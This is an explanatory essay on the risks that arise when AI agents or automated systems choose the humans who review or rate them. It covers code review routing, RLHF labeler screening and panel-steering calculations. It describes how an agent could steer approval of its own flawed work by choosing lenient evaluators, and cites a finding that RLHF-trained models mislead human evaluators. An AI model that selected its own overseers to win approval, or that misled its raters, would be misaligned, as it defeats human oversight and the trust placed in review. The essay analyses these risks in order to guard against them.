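# Risks when AI systems select the humans who will evaluate them

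## How automated systems choose human evaluators

In automated evaluator selection, software decides which people will judge a piece of work, such as a scientific paper, a change to a computer program or an answer from a chatbot. These people, the evaluators, differ in what they know, how strict they are and what they value, so the choice of evaluators can change a verdict even when all of them are honest. This becomes a risk when the selector (the system or party that picks the evaluators), or someone with influence over it, gains from a particular verdict.

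*A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol that lets AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps) look people up and contact them. A registry lists each person's role, skills, contact channels and current availability. In a simulated demonstration, an agent running on GPT-4 has to repair an online checkout service that is leaking memory. It searches the registry for someone who is available and tagged "kubernetes", after the software that runs the service. The search returns Bob, a senior engineer who is also tagged "approver". The agent asks Bob which of two configuration files to edit, applies the fix and stops, because the protocol requires permission to restart live servers. Bob gets a Slack message with the changes and a red approval button. He reads the changes and clicks the button, and the agent restarts the service.

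Nothing goes wrong here, and the agent has no real choice to make, because Bob's is the only entry the set-up mentions. In a company with forty engineers, it would have a choice. The search sets conditions a person must meet but doesn't rank the people who meet them, and the agent that wrote the fix also writes the search. Some of the forty will be lenient evaluators, more likely than their colleagues to approve a flawed change, so the terms of the search could determine whether the fix is examined closely. *Introducing A2H* (2026), from the communications company Twilio, presents a different protocol with the same name, in which agents send such requests to their own principals, the people they serve, and so have much less to choose.

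### Human feedback and reward models

Evaluators also shape AI systems much earlier, during training. Developers first train a language model to predict text and then to imitate good answers written by people. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they show people several answers to the same question and ask which is best. These people are called labelers, or in some papers annotators or teachers. Nobody could rate every answer a model might give, so developers use the labelers' choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how people would rate new answers. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model towards answers with high scores.

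*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) sets out the usual assumption behind a reward model, which is that every answer has a hidden reward r and a labeler prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, so equal rewards give 50% and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. The formula has no term for the labeler, although labelers differ in expertise, attention and values. If the labelers who happen to compare medical answers like a confident tone, the reward model will score confident medical answers highly, including ones no labeler saw, and the language model will learn to write them.

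### Where selection acts

Developers who set up RLHF have to decide how many labelers to use, what qualifications to require, whether to choose labelers at random, whether to remove those who give too many unexpected answers, and how to combine their judgments. Coyne (2026) observes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that technical reports often justify these decisions only partly or not at all. Much the same decisions come up in code review and at scientific conferences, and software can make or influence each of them.

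Selection starts with who enters the pool of possible evaluators. Angelo (2026) reported in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills'* that Mercor, a company that hires contractors to rate AI outputs, uses an AI to interview applicants and has its staff review the interviews. Its competitor micro1 says in *Sourcing, vetting, and training experts* that its AI interviewer talks to thousands of people a day, and that candidates then take a labeling test in their specialty. Applicants who fail at this stage never rate anything, so the finished ratings don't reflect what they would have said.

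People in the pool may be eligible to evaluate only some items. Labelers may have to pass a further screening test, and software projects restrict who may approve which changes. The code-hosting company GitLab runs an AI feature that recommends human reviewers for a proposed change. According to GitLab's *Automatic reviewer assignment and recommendations*, the feature works from each project's approval rules. If a project has only the default rule, the feature considers only direct members who can approve and merge the change, which excludes people whose access comes through a parent group.

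The next step is routing, in which the system sends a particular item to one evaluator or to a group chosen for that item, called a panel. GitLab's feature compares the eligible people on availability, the number of reviews waiting for them, local time and recent activity. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), a proposal for code review run largely by agents, would add expertise, review history and familiarity with the code. Conferences use similar software to match papers to reviewers. Routing is easy to overlook because it happens before there are any votes to count. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) point out in *Feedback Gerrymandering* that a model can be trained exactly as intended and still learn from a skewed set of judgments if whoever assigns the labelers has skewed who judges what.

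A selector may also be able to remove evaluators or ask for others. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that companies had dropped contractors who used AI to do their rating work. The people who check for this look for signs such as repetitive wording and suspiciously fast work. Under their instructions, they may not use AI-detection tools, which the instructions describe as unreliable, or tell a suspected contractor what gave them away. Humans make the decision in this case, and they have a good reason, since ratings from a chatbot defeat the purpose of asking people. But an AI selector with the same power could drop raters for giving unfavorable ratings, and a contractor who never hears the grounds for suspicion would struggle to tell which reason applied.

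Finally, some votes can count for more than others. A common refinement of the reward-model formula gives each labeler a reliability number β, so that the probability of preferring A becomes σ(β(r(A) − r(B))). With a reward gap of 1, a labeler with β = 3 picks the better answer about 95% of the time, and one with β = 0.2 about 55%. When the fit starts from equal rewards, a comparison by the first labeler initially has fifteen times as much effect on the rewards as one by the second. Whatever estimates β therefore determines how much each labeler's votes count. A single β per person is crude, because the same labeler may be reliable on law and unreliable on medicine. Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022 and Coyne discusses, makes the weighting more explicit. It models every labeler in a dataset separately, and the person using the system states which people or groups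 should decide its output, and in what proportions.

### Three relations between the selector and the party under judgment

All of these powers are ordinary parts of running a review. How concerning they are depends on the selector's relationship to the party being evaluated.

In the checkout demonstration, the agent that wrote the patch also found the engineer who would approve it. Software platforms already block the crudest way for authors to control their own reviews. GitHub, where many programmers share code, does not let an account approve its own pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). But according to GitHub's *Requesting a pull request review*, anyone with write access to a project can ask a specific person to review a change, so an agent with that access can request someone who will approve its work.

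A selector may instead learn from the verdicts, or earn reward through them. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) describes a simulated learner that must learn which options people value most and can choose which teacher to consult. On a conference-recommendation task, it earned more reward throughout training than a version with randomly chosen teachers, which tried all the options about equally often and typically failed to find the best one. Selection worked as intended here, because the learner did better by asking more informative questions. But if a system earns reward for approval, the same ability to distinguish teachers can lead it to choose the most lenient one. According to the 2023 paper, standard RLHF does not let the model choose its teachers, but the RLHF survey by Liu and colleagues covers several methods that choose them, including one that picks the next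 comparison and the labeler together.

The selector can also be a separate system that someone else can influence. GitLab's reviewer recommendation feature did not write the change and does not benefit from its approval, but a user with the right role in the project picks from the recommended names and can refresh the list to get new ones. A related GitLab setting automatically assigns the people responsible for the changed files, but only if the change has no human reviewer yet, so an author can prevent this by naming a colleague first. Approval rules limit whose approval counts, but the author can still look for a favorable reviewer within those limits.

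These relations can overlap. For example, an agent that picks its own approvers and whose training rewards it for approvals is both the party being judged and a selector that learns from verdicts. Any of these relations can lead to capture, meaning that the choice of evaluators serves the party being judged instead of the people who rely on the verdict.

### Case selection, framing and persuasion

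Selection, as used here, changes only who gives the verdict. Every evaluator may be careful and sincere, and may see exactly what any other evaluator would have seen. Other influences on human review work differently, so a safeguard against one may give no protection against another.

Case selection determines whether a person sees the work at all. *READY or Not* (2026), which studies how companies deploy agents, analyses one such rule. After an agent finishes a task, the system computes a score s for the result. It accepts the result automatically if s is at or above a threshold τ and sends it to human review otherwise. Raising τ sends more cases to people, but the rule does not specify which people. Researchers treat choosing cases and choosing reviewers as related but distinct problems. *JABER* (2026), a paper on checking data labels, describes how research on "learning to defer" first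 addressed when a machine should rely on a human expert, and only later how to assign tasks among experts with different abilities.

A single system can decide both whether a human reviews a piece of work and who that human is. *Assign PR reviewers with a Claude managed agent*, a guide from the software vendor Port, explains how to set up an agent that rates each proposed code change as low, medium or high risk. The agent approves low-risk changes itself. For the rest, it requests up to two reviewers from among the people who have edited the affected files most recently and most often. A dangerous change that the agent rates as low risk may therefore get no human review, and a change that it rates correctly may still go to the wrong reviewer. The guide's instructions partly guard against the first error by forbidding automatic approval for any service that the company has marked as critical.

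Framing influences evaluators through what they see. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small trial in which four people rated a conference submission with the help of the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6; the original ratings had been 3, 6, 6 and 8. The narrower spread is what one would expect if the critique had pulled the ratings together, but four raters are too few to show that it did. Something similar may happen in code review, where *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an association between how agents describe their changes and whether those changes get merged. Working conditions matter too. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points to research in which the strength of human approval as a check depended on workload, interface design and how familiar the task had become.

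Persuasion is an attempt to win over an evaluator who already has the job. Port's guide guards against this by instructing its AI reviewer to ignore any order to approve that appears in a proposed change, including in comments that claim to come from an administrator. Human reviewers can face the same tactics.

The agent in the checkout demonstration had some control over all of this. Its confidence score determined whether it asked about the ambiguous file, it found Bob through its search, and it wrote the question that Bob read. The protocol required permission for the restart, so the agent could not decide whether to ask about that. This rule limits the agent's control over case selection but still lets it choose who gives the permission.

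### Why organisations automate the choice

The most obvious reason to automate the choice of evaluators is scale. Mercor told Angelo that it had hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, and some projects for OpenAI have more than ten thousand, according to an internal document that Cox obtained. No manager can know that many people well enough to assign their work by hand. Code review has a similar problem on a smaller scale, and AI is making it worse. Port justifies its product in *Smart PR reviewer assignment using AI* on the grounds that agents and developers now produce so many changes that finding a suitable reviewer holds up the work, and that people who choose by hand often pick someone who is already overloaded. Delays matter more when the author is an agent, because it works in milliseconds and may have to wait minutes or hours for a human reply.

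Expertise and cost are both reasons to match evaluators to questions. Mercor's advertised rates ran from $10 an hour for bilingual contractors to $150 for finance experts, and the company said it paid out about $2 million a day in total. At those rates, it wastes money to ask a finance expert about an answer that anyone could judge, or to pay for a medical opinion from someone who cannot give a good one. Methods that choose labelers by their likely reliability are meant to get more information from the same budget.

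To choose evaluators well, a selector needs to know what each person is good at, and their past judgments are the obvious source. Those judgments can also show which way each person tends to lean. The experiments by Liu and colleagues on feedback gerrymandering use past judgments to predict how each labeler will rate an item before deciding whom to ask.

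## How far the choice of evaluators can change a verdict

A selector that can roughly predict how people will vote can influence the result without changing any votes. Suppose 30% of a large pool would approve a certain flawed item and 70% would reject it. For this item, the 30% are the lenient evaluators. Everyone votes sincerely, nobody confers, and the majority decides.

If the selector draws three people at random, the item passes when at least two of them are lenient. The chance of exactly two is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189, where the 3 is there because any of the three could be the strict one. The chance of three is 0.3³ = 0.027. A random panel approves the flawed item 21.6% of the time, which is better than the 30% for a single randomly chosen evaluator.

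Suppose the selector has a weak predictor that flags 70% of the lenient evaluators and, by mistake, 20% of the others. Of every 1,000 people in the pool, 300 are lenient, and the predictor flags 210 of them. It also flags 140 of the other 700, so 60% of the 350 flagged people are lenient. A panel of three from this group approves the item with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.432 + 0.216, or 64.8%. Although two in five of the flagged people are not lenient, the steered panel passes the flawed item three times as often as the random one.

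### Why adding reviewers does not help

Calculations for different panel sizes show that enlarging an unreliable panel, an obvious response, widens the gap between a random panel's chance of approving the item and a steered panel's. With five seats, the item needs three approvals. A random panel's chance of approving it is 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵, or 16.3%. Replacing 0.3 and 0.7 with 0.6 and 0.4 gives 68.3% for a steered panel.

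| Seats | Random panel approves | Steered panel approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 68.3% |
| 7 | 12.6% | 71.0% |
| 11 | 7.8% | 75.3% |

Adding two people to a panel of three can change the verdict only if the first three split two to one and both newcomers side with the minority. If each member approves with probability p, the newcomers overturn a rejection with probability 3p(1 − p)² × p² and an approval with probability 3p²(1 − p) × (1 − p)². The panel's chance of approving therefore changes by the difference, 3p²(1 − p)²(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half and positive when it is above. The change is −5.3 percentage points at p = 0.3 and +3.5 at p = 0.6, matching the table's changes from three seats to five.

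This is the Condorcet jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states that if all members judge independently and have the same chance of being right, and that chance is above one half, then a majority becomes more likely to be right as the (odd) group grows, and its reliability approaches certainty. In the example, a randomly drawn evaluator is right 70% of the time and a steered one 40%, so enlarging a steered panel makes its majority more likely to be wrong. A safeguard has to raise the average member's chance of being right, for instance by reserving some seats for a random draw or capping any one person's chance of receiving the item.

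Simulations by Liu and colleagues, which used real ratings of how hazardous road videos looked, provide some evidence on panel size. Steering the choice of raters towards high ratings raised the trained model's scores by 3.58 points out of 100 with three raters per video and by 3.87 with six. Steering towards low ratings cut the scores by 3.46 points with three raters and 2.47 with six. Overall, doubling the panel left most of the effect in place but did not amplify it. These panels averaged their ratings instead of voting, so their results had no tipping point at one half.

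### What the size of the effect depends on

The predictor in the example is 3.5 times as likely to flag a lenient evaluator as a strict one, so using it to choose the panel multiplies the odds that a member is lenient by 3.5, from 3:7 to 3:2. In other cases, the odds are likewise multiplied by the ratio of the rates at which the predictor flags lenient and strict evaluators.

Steering has no effect when all evaluators agree. If nobody in the pool would approve the item, there are no lenient evaluators to select, and if everybody would, a random panel approves it anyway. For an item that 5% of the pool would approve, steering raises the approval rate of a three-person panel from 0.7% to 6.5%, which is about nine times as high but still low. The gap between steered and random panels peaks at about 44 percentage points, for items that roughly 35% of the pool would approve. Once more than about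 22% of the pool would approve, most of the people this predictor flags are lenient, so enlarging a steered panel raises its approval rate further. Below that level, adding seats lowers the rate.

How well a selector can predict evaluators' ratings matters as much as how much the evaluators disagree. A predictor that is as likely to flag a strict evaluator as a lenient one has no effect on the verdict, but a perfect predictor makes approval certain if the pool is large. In the road-video simulations, when Liu and colleagues linked 16 past ratings to each person, the gap between models steered upwards and models steered downwards was 2.31 points. It grew to 4.91 points with 64 ratings and 7.04 with all 288. The researchers also fixed how many videos each person rated. Under that rule, knowing who is generous in general doesn't help a selector raise ratings overall, because it can't give generous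 people more videos. It has to predict which videos each person will rate generously. To raise the ratings of a single item, though, it can still assign generous people to that item and strict people to others.

A small pool limits how far a selector can steer the verdict. In a company with forty engineers, the predictor would flag about fourteen, more than enough to fill a panel of five. In a team of ten with three lenient members, even a selector with perfect predictions of everyone's vote could secure a majority on a panel of three or five, but not on a panel of seven, which needs four approvals. So adding reviewers does help once the panel takes up most of the pool, and a panel of everyone leaves nothing to select. Large conferences and labeling companies have thousands of evaluators, so their panels take up only a small fraction of the pool.

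The voting rule also affects the verdict. If all three members must approve, the flawed item passes a random panel 2.7% of the time (0.3³) and a steered one 21.6% (0.6³). Moro and Van der Linden (2022), in *Exclusion of Extreme Jurors and Minority Representation*, multiply individual probabilities in the same way to model American juries, which in most trials must be unanimous to convict. Unanimity lowers the steered panel's error rate to that of a random panel under majority rule, but steering now multiplies the error rate by eight instead of three. Unanimity also rejects more sound items. An item that 90% of the pool would approve passes a random panel of three 97.2% of the time by majority and only 72.9% by unanimity. A selector can also block an item by choosing just one strict evaluator.

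### How much real evaluators differ

The 30% in the example is an assumption, but people often approve flawed work at that rate or higher. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), evaluators had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long text. In one of two versions of the RLHF training, they accepted 41.0% of the model's wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. Because 65.1% is above half, larger random panels could make verdicts worse even if the AI did not steer the selection.

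These are averages over many answers, though. An average of 41% could mean that each wrong answer fools 41% of people, in which case a selector could change many verdicts through its choice of evaluators. Or 41% of the wrong answers might fool everyone and the rest no one, and then the choice would make no difference. Several people have to judge the same answer to tell these cases apart.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, analysed about 6,000 reviewer scores from the 2014 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They split each score into the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. On a ten-point scale, the variances were 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for particular opinion.

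Cortes and Lawrence assume that all three parts follow a normal distribution. With these variances, reviewers' scores for a given paper have a standard deviation of √(0.24 + 1.27), or 1.23 points, around its shared quality. A paper whose quality is 0.64 points below the acceptance bar would get a passing score from 30% of reviewers, and one that is two points below would get it from about 5%. The flawed item in the example is thus comparable to a paper that narrowly misses the bar, and it would be much harder to get a clearly bad paper accepted by choosing its reviewers.

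Suppose a selector can identify only general leniency and picks reviewers one standard deviation more lenient than average. The share who would pass the near miss rises from 30% to about 45%, and the chance that a panel of three passes it rises from 21.6% to 42%. But a typical reviewer on that panel is still more likely to fail it than pass it. To raise the share to 60% through leniency alone, the selector would need reviewers so lenient that only about 3% of the pool would qualify. Otherwise it has to predict reviewers' opinions about particular papers.

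Nobody knows how predictable those opinions are. The 1.27 includes both lasting differences in expertise and taste and passing lapses of attention, and a selector could exploit only the lasting differences. Ratings of AI outputs have the same problem. *DICES Dataset* (2023) presents over 2.5 million ratings of the safety of chatbot conversations, and it lists separating sincere differences of belief from rater error and poor task design as future work.

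Evaluators' general leniency may matter more in other tasks than in reviewing papers. For the NeurIPS papers, the variance in leniency was 0.19 times the variance in quality. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), in which people rated the quality of reviews, found a ratio of about 0.45 for most types of evaluator and 0.78 for paper authors.

For labelers, the closest measurement comes from ratings that OpenAI collected while developing RLHF. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalysed 6,312 of these ratings, in which 15 trained people scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7. The paper uses a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, which treats the log-odds of a higher rating as the quality of the summary minus the difficulty of the criterion, the severity of the rater and the threshold for that rating.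 A rater whose severity is 1.25 lower has 3.5 times the odds of giving the higher rating, the same shift that the predictor produces in the worked example. Most of the 15 raters had severities near zero, but three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe.

An uneven match between raters and systems can reorder a ranking without anyone intending it. In the raw averages, a model called T5 came first among the AI systems. After Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish adjusted for differences between raters, two models trained with human feedback overtook both T5 and the summaries written by people. Severe raters had scored one of those two models. Many of the estimates rest on few ratings, and the paper presents the analysis as a proof of concept.

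Whether a rater counts as lenient also depends on the question being asked. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applies a Rasch model to hate-speech ratings, including those of 11,143 people. In that paper, a "severe" rater has a high threshold for calling a comment hateful, and would seem lenient to anyone trying to remove hateful comments.

Experiments with duplicate committees show how much verdicts can vary by chance. At NeurIPS 2014, two randomly formed committees reviewed the same 166 papers. They both accepted 22 and disagreed on 43, and each committee accepted about 26% overall. A selector that knew both verdicts in advance and could choose the committee for each paper could have set the acceptance rate anywhere from 13% to 39%, even though both committees were honest.

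*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment at NeurIPS 2021, in which another committee would again have changed about half of the list of accepted papers. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimates from 134,912 reviews at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, that a fresh committee would reverse 20–25% of decisions. This estimate may be too low, since the method gave 21.9% when Huang tested it against the 2021 experiment, where the comparable figure was 26.6%.

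### When judgments are correlated

All the panel calculations treat votes as independent. Condorcet's theorem makes the same assumption, which Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call "notoriously violated". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a secret ballot does not make votes independent, because voters share evidence, concepts and working conditions. If misleading evidence fools one voter, it has probably fooled others.

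For a single item, random selection from a large pool makes the evaluators' errors independent. The 30% already includes everyone the item would mislead, so learning that one randomly chosen member is lenient tells you nothing about the next. Correlation matters across many items. Suppose half of all flawed items are easy to catch and would fool 10% of the pool, while the other half are deceptive and would fool 50%, so the average is still 30%. Random panels of three now approve 26.4% of flawed items instead of 21.6%, and steered panels approve 53.3% instead of 64.8%. Steering has less effect because it changes few verdicts on the easy items.

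Panel size also matters less. A random panel approves about a quarter of the flawed items however large it is, because it judges the deceptive ones correctly only half the time. A very large steered panel approves half of them all. In the extreme case, where 30% of flawed items fool everyone and the rest fool no one, both kinds of panel approve 30% of flawed items at any size.

Discussion creates a different kind of correlation, because members influence each other after the selector has chosen them. If everyone copied one opinion leader, a panel of any size would behave like a single evaluator, approving the flawed item 30% of the time when chosen at random and 60% when steered. The selector would then need to place only the leader. Real panels seem far from this. Huang cites research in which disagreement among ICLR reviewers fell by only 9–10% after authors replied to the reviews. Huang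 also cites a large randomized trial that found no evidence that whoever opens a discussion has outsized influence on the outcome. In peer review, at least, a selector would probably have to steer most of the seats.

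## Screening labelers, and when screening is bias

The calculations above concern an item with a known flaw, but labelers often judge outputs that have no agreed right answer. Suppose a company hires only labelers who find blunt answers rude. This skews the data if the company wants to learn what the public thinks of blunt answers, but it is a good choice if the company wants a chatbot that follows its polite house style. Whether a choice of labelers is biased depends on their purpose, which Coyne argues developers rarely state explicitly.

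### Three roles for labelers

In the first role, which Coyne calls extension, labelers apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide, so the best labeler is the one who most reliably answers as the designers would. The designers can overrule anyone they think got a case wrong, and it is good practice to drop labelers who often disagree with them. Selection is biased here if it pulls the labels away from the designers' view, for example by favoring labelers who are easily pleased by the model under training.

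In the second role, labelers supply evidence, which can give the designers a reason to change their minds. If the question is whether a chatbot gave the correct dose of a medicine, the company should choose people with medical expertise and may exclude everyone else. Choosing among the experts by the answer they are likely to give would be bias. If the question is what a community thinks, such as whether it is offensive to repeat the swear words in a popular song, the company needs a representative sample or people who are unusually good at judging what others think. Removing people who are easily offended would be bias, because their views are part of what the company is trying to measure.

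In their third role, labelers have the authority to settle a question because they are members of the public, whether or not they know more than the designers. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. The labelers act as a kind of small legislature, and their authority depends on choosing them randomly or representatively and on the developer agreeing to be bound by their decisions. In this role, any screening by opinion is bias, and so is a test of expertise that makes the group unrepresentative.

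One group of labelers can sometimes fill two roles. A jury, for example, has authority partly because its members are randomly selected citizens and partly because it tends to reach the truth. Coyne argues that labelers cannot be both an extension of the designers and an authority, because choosing people who agree with the designers, and overruling them when they don't, removes the independence that authority requires. A company that does this and still presents its labelers as the voice of the public seems to hand over responsibility while keeping control.

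Coyne considers several objections to the idea that labelers could have authority at all. One is that a labeler who calls an output harmful is only reporting a belief. Coyne replies that many of the questions are so open that answering them is closer to making a decision. Another objection is that labelers answer to the designers who set up the process. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and then accept their rulings. But such agencies usually have some legal protection against dismissal for an unwelcome ruling, and contractors who can lose their work without being told why have none.

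Someone also has to decide which role a question calls for. Coyne's test is whether the answer depends on facts that hold whatever anyone believes, on what a community values, or on neither. People disagree about which of these describes harmfulness, so one person may call an exclusion quality control while another calls it bias. They may also disagree about who is an expert. Coyne points out that sometimes only people in a particular situation can foresee how an output would hurt them, and a test of formal qualifications could exclude them. Coyne recommends splitting broad qualities such as helpfulness into parts and collecting separate labels for each. This costs more and leaves open how much each part should count. Still, if a developer states the role before screening, outsiders can check the screening against it.

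### What agreement can show

High agreement among labelers cannot show that the screening was sound. Suppose 70% of labelers would accept an output and 30% would object to it. Two randomly chosen labelers agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. If a company checks its labelers against a model that accepts the output, and removes everyone who disagrees, agreement rises to 100% and the data no longer contains any objections. If the model had rejected the output, the company would have removed the other 70%, and agreement would again have been 100%, but with the opposite verdict.

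Agreement on this output doesn't even show that the remaining labelers are paying attention. The same 70–30 split could come from 40 careful labelers who accept the output and 60 who answer at random, with 30 accepting it and 30 rejecting it. Removing everyone who objects leaves the 40 careful labelers and 30 guessers, who all agree. Identifying the guessers would take more questions.

The removals also affect judgments of other outputs. Suppose the 30 people who objected to the first output would all object to a second one, along with 28 of the other 70. The full group would reject the second output by 58 to 42, but the screened group would accept it by 42 to 28.

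A reward model trained on the screened labels would also be overconfident. If 70% of labelers prefer answer A to answer B, the usual formula implies a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If screening leaves only labelers who prefer A, a larger gap always fits the data better, so only limits that developers build into training stop it from growing. The model learns that A is far better, even though 30% of the original labelers preferred B.

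Whether the removals were wrong depends on the labelers' role. If they were there to apply the judgment of designers who accept the output, the 30% were doing the job badly. If the output recommended a dose and the 30% were pharmacists, the company discarded its best evidence. If the company wanted to know what a community thinks, the 70–30 split was the finding. If the labelers had authority to decide, the company took away some people's votes.

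Filtering existing data has a similar effect. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) reports that filtering raised one measure of agreement between two annotators from 0.38 to 0.49, but warns against treating such a figure as a corrected version of the original, because it describes only the data that remain.

### How developers and labeling firms screen

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, describes screening for extension. According to Coyne, the researchers compared applicants' rankings of outputs with their own, graded applicants' written answers to sensitive prompts, and used 75% agreement with the researchers as a soft cutoff. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, so the screening mostly suited its purpose. Coyne notes an inconsistency in that applicants also had to assess how well they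 could identify sensitive speech about different groups, which suggests that the researchers wanted knowledge they lacked.

Anthropic's researchers did almost the opposite that year, letting labelers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They chose labelers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. They did not filter by agreement, though they banned a small number of people for very poor work. Coyne reads this as an evidence role, slightly weakened because the researchers' own views could reach the labelers through a Slack channel for discussing hard cases.

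More recently, labeling firms have begun screening applicants with AI interviews. Mercor tells applicants that its AI interview is the "standard and only method for screening candidates". The AI asks about the role for about 20 minutes and evaluates the answers, and staff then review the interview. Applicants can retake an interview up to three times but cannot get the recording or transcript. The result carries over to other listings that use the same interview, so one poor assessment can count against a person on several projects. Mercor told Angelo that 80% of the contractors it hired in 2025 were based in the US. Such a group may suit questions about American law, but it is a poor basis for learning what people elsewhere find offensive.

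The company micro1 needed more than 1,400 experts in one month for its human-data business, which supplies people to train and evaluate AI. According to micro1's *The 1,400 Hiring Sprint*, more than 100,000 people applied and no recruiters were free to phone them, so an AI recruiter called Zara conducted all of the first-round interviews, over 25,000 in total. On these figures, which come from the company's marketing, roughly one interviewee in eighteen got a job.

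*Zara* (Yazdani, Mahajan and Ansari, 2025) describes how the system worked at that time. OpenAI's GPT-4o asked the questions, adapted them to the answers and wrote an assessment. Human recruiters then reviewed the assessments of promising candidates. This review can catch an unsuitable candidate whom the model rated highly, but it will miss a suitable one whom the model rejected. Over three days, 4,820 interviews were unsuccessful. About one in ten of those candidates asked for feedback, which GPT-4o also wrote. Its instructions called for "sugar-coated" language and ruled out comments on soft skills or communication, so a candidate who failed on communication would not have learned this from the feedback.

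If people admitted this way later rated OpenAI's models, GPT-4o would have helped choose the people who evaluated its own developer's products. Nothing in the paper suggests that anyone exploited this, and answers to programming questions reveal little about how someone would rate a chatbot. Still, a model might favor applicants who express themselves as it does, and those applicants might favor its answers. A company would need ratings from some of the applicants the model rejected to test this.

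*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that AI interviews can identify skilled people. It reports two field experiments with micro1's interviewer; two of its four authors are affiliated with micro1. The jobs were technical, mostly junior, and did not involve labeling. In the first experiment, 1,108 candidates completed the AI interview, and whether a recruiter saw the resulting report was randomized. Hiring managers, who did not know which recruiters had seen reports, passed 46% of the candidates shortlisted with a report and 29% of those shortlisted without one. In the second, with 34,493 applicants for one job, the difference was 20 percentage points, but its standard error was 11.8 points, so it could more easily be due to chance.

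Part of the gain probably came from checking résumé claims. About 21% of those who completed the interview in the second experiment had listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An independent expert who scored 60 recorded interviews agreed with 96.1% of the AI's judgments about whether a candidate had shown any proficiency. These results support using AI interviews to choose labelers for factual questions, but they don't show that the people chosen would represent a public. Human review also added little check on the AI, because recruiters typically relied on its ratings without opening the recording or transcript.

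The interview also changed who remained. About 75% of invited applicants never completed it. Résumé quality, education, experience and gender together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out, and Aka and colleagues think motivation to find a job mattered more. In an experiment they cite by Avery and colleagues (2026), requiring an AI-evaluated interview cut the share of applicants who continued by about 53% and especially deterred women and the most qualified applicants. Some applicants may leave because they dislike being assessed by an algorithm. Losing them might not matter much to an employer looking for programmers, but a company studying public attitudes to AI would lose people whose opinions it particularly needs.

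### Telling error from dissent

Some labelers do bad work, and removing them improves the data in any of the three roles. One contractor, who had worked on models for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training. A random answer neither extends anyone's judgment nor provides evidence, and each deliberately wrong answer can cancel an honest one. If a developer refused to remove anyone, such people could outvote careful labelers on close questions.

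It is safest to remove labelers for answers that no sincere person could give. Hidden questions with known answers work well if the labeler only has to follow an instruction to select the second option, or choose between a sensible reply and gibberish. If the "known" answer is the designers' view of a contested joke, the question tests opinion, which is appropriate only for extension. Published descriptions of quality control need to separate these cases. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how language-technology papers from 2018 to 2025 reported their labeling, uses a single yes-or-no category for attention checks, questions with known answers, repeated questions and the removal of low-quality work. Readers can't tell from a "yes" whether a project removed inattention or disagreement.

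Asking the same questions twice distinguishes labelers who carefully disagree with the designers from those who guess, even when their agreement scores are the same. Suppose one labeler is careful but disagrees with the designers on 30% of two-way choices. Another guesses 60% of the time and otherwise answers as the designers would. Both agree with the designers 70% of the time, because half the guesses match, so both miss a 75% cutoff. When asked again, the first labeler gives nearly the same answers, while the second repeats an earlier answer only 58% of the time. The gap will be smaller in practice, since careful people sometimes change their minds and guessers may remember what they chose.

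Labelers' reasons provide another test. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) uses HateXplain, a dataset in which people labeled posts and highlighted the words that justified each label. The paper examines posts that some people labeled hateful and others merely offensive. It measures the overlap between two people's highlights as the number of words both highlighted divided by the number at least one of them highlighted. Among pairs who gave different labels, 73.1% had an overlap of at least 0.3, and 58.2% had more than 0.5. Some had highlighted exactly the same words. Most of these people had evidently noticed the same evidence but differed on what counts as hateful. The measure is less informative for a short post with one obvious slur, where even a hasty reader would highlight the right word.

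Researchers can also ask labelers to explain their disagreements. The annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, sorted theirs into errors, subjective differences and cases where more than one answer could be correct. Depending on the question, they had originally given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments. After they corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, and the annotators usually accepted each other's readings as valid. A company that had removed people for low initial agreement would often have penalized them for answers that were compatible with everyone else's.

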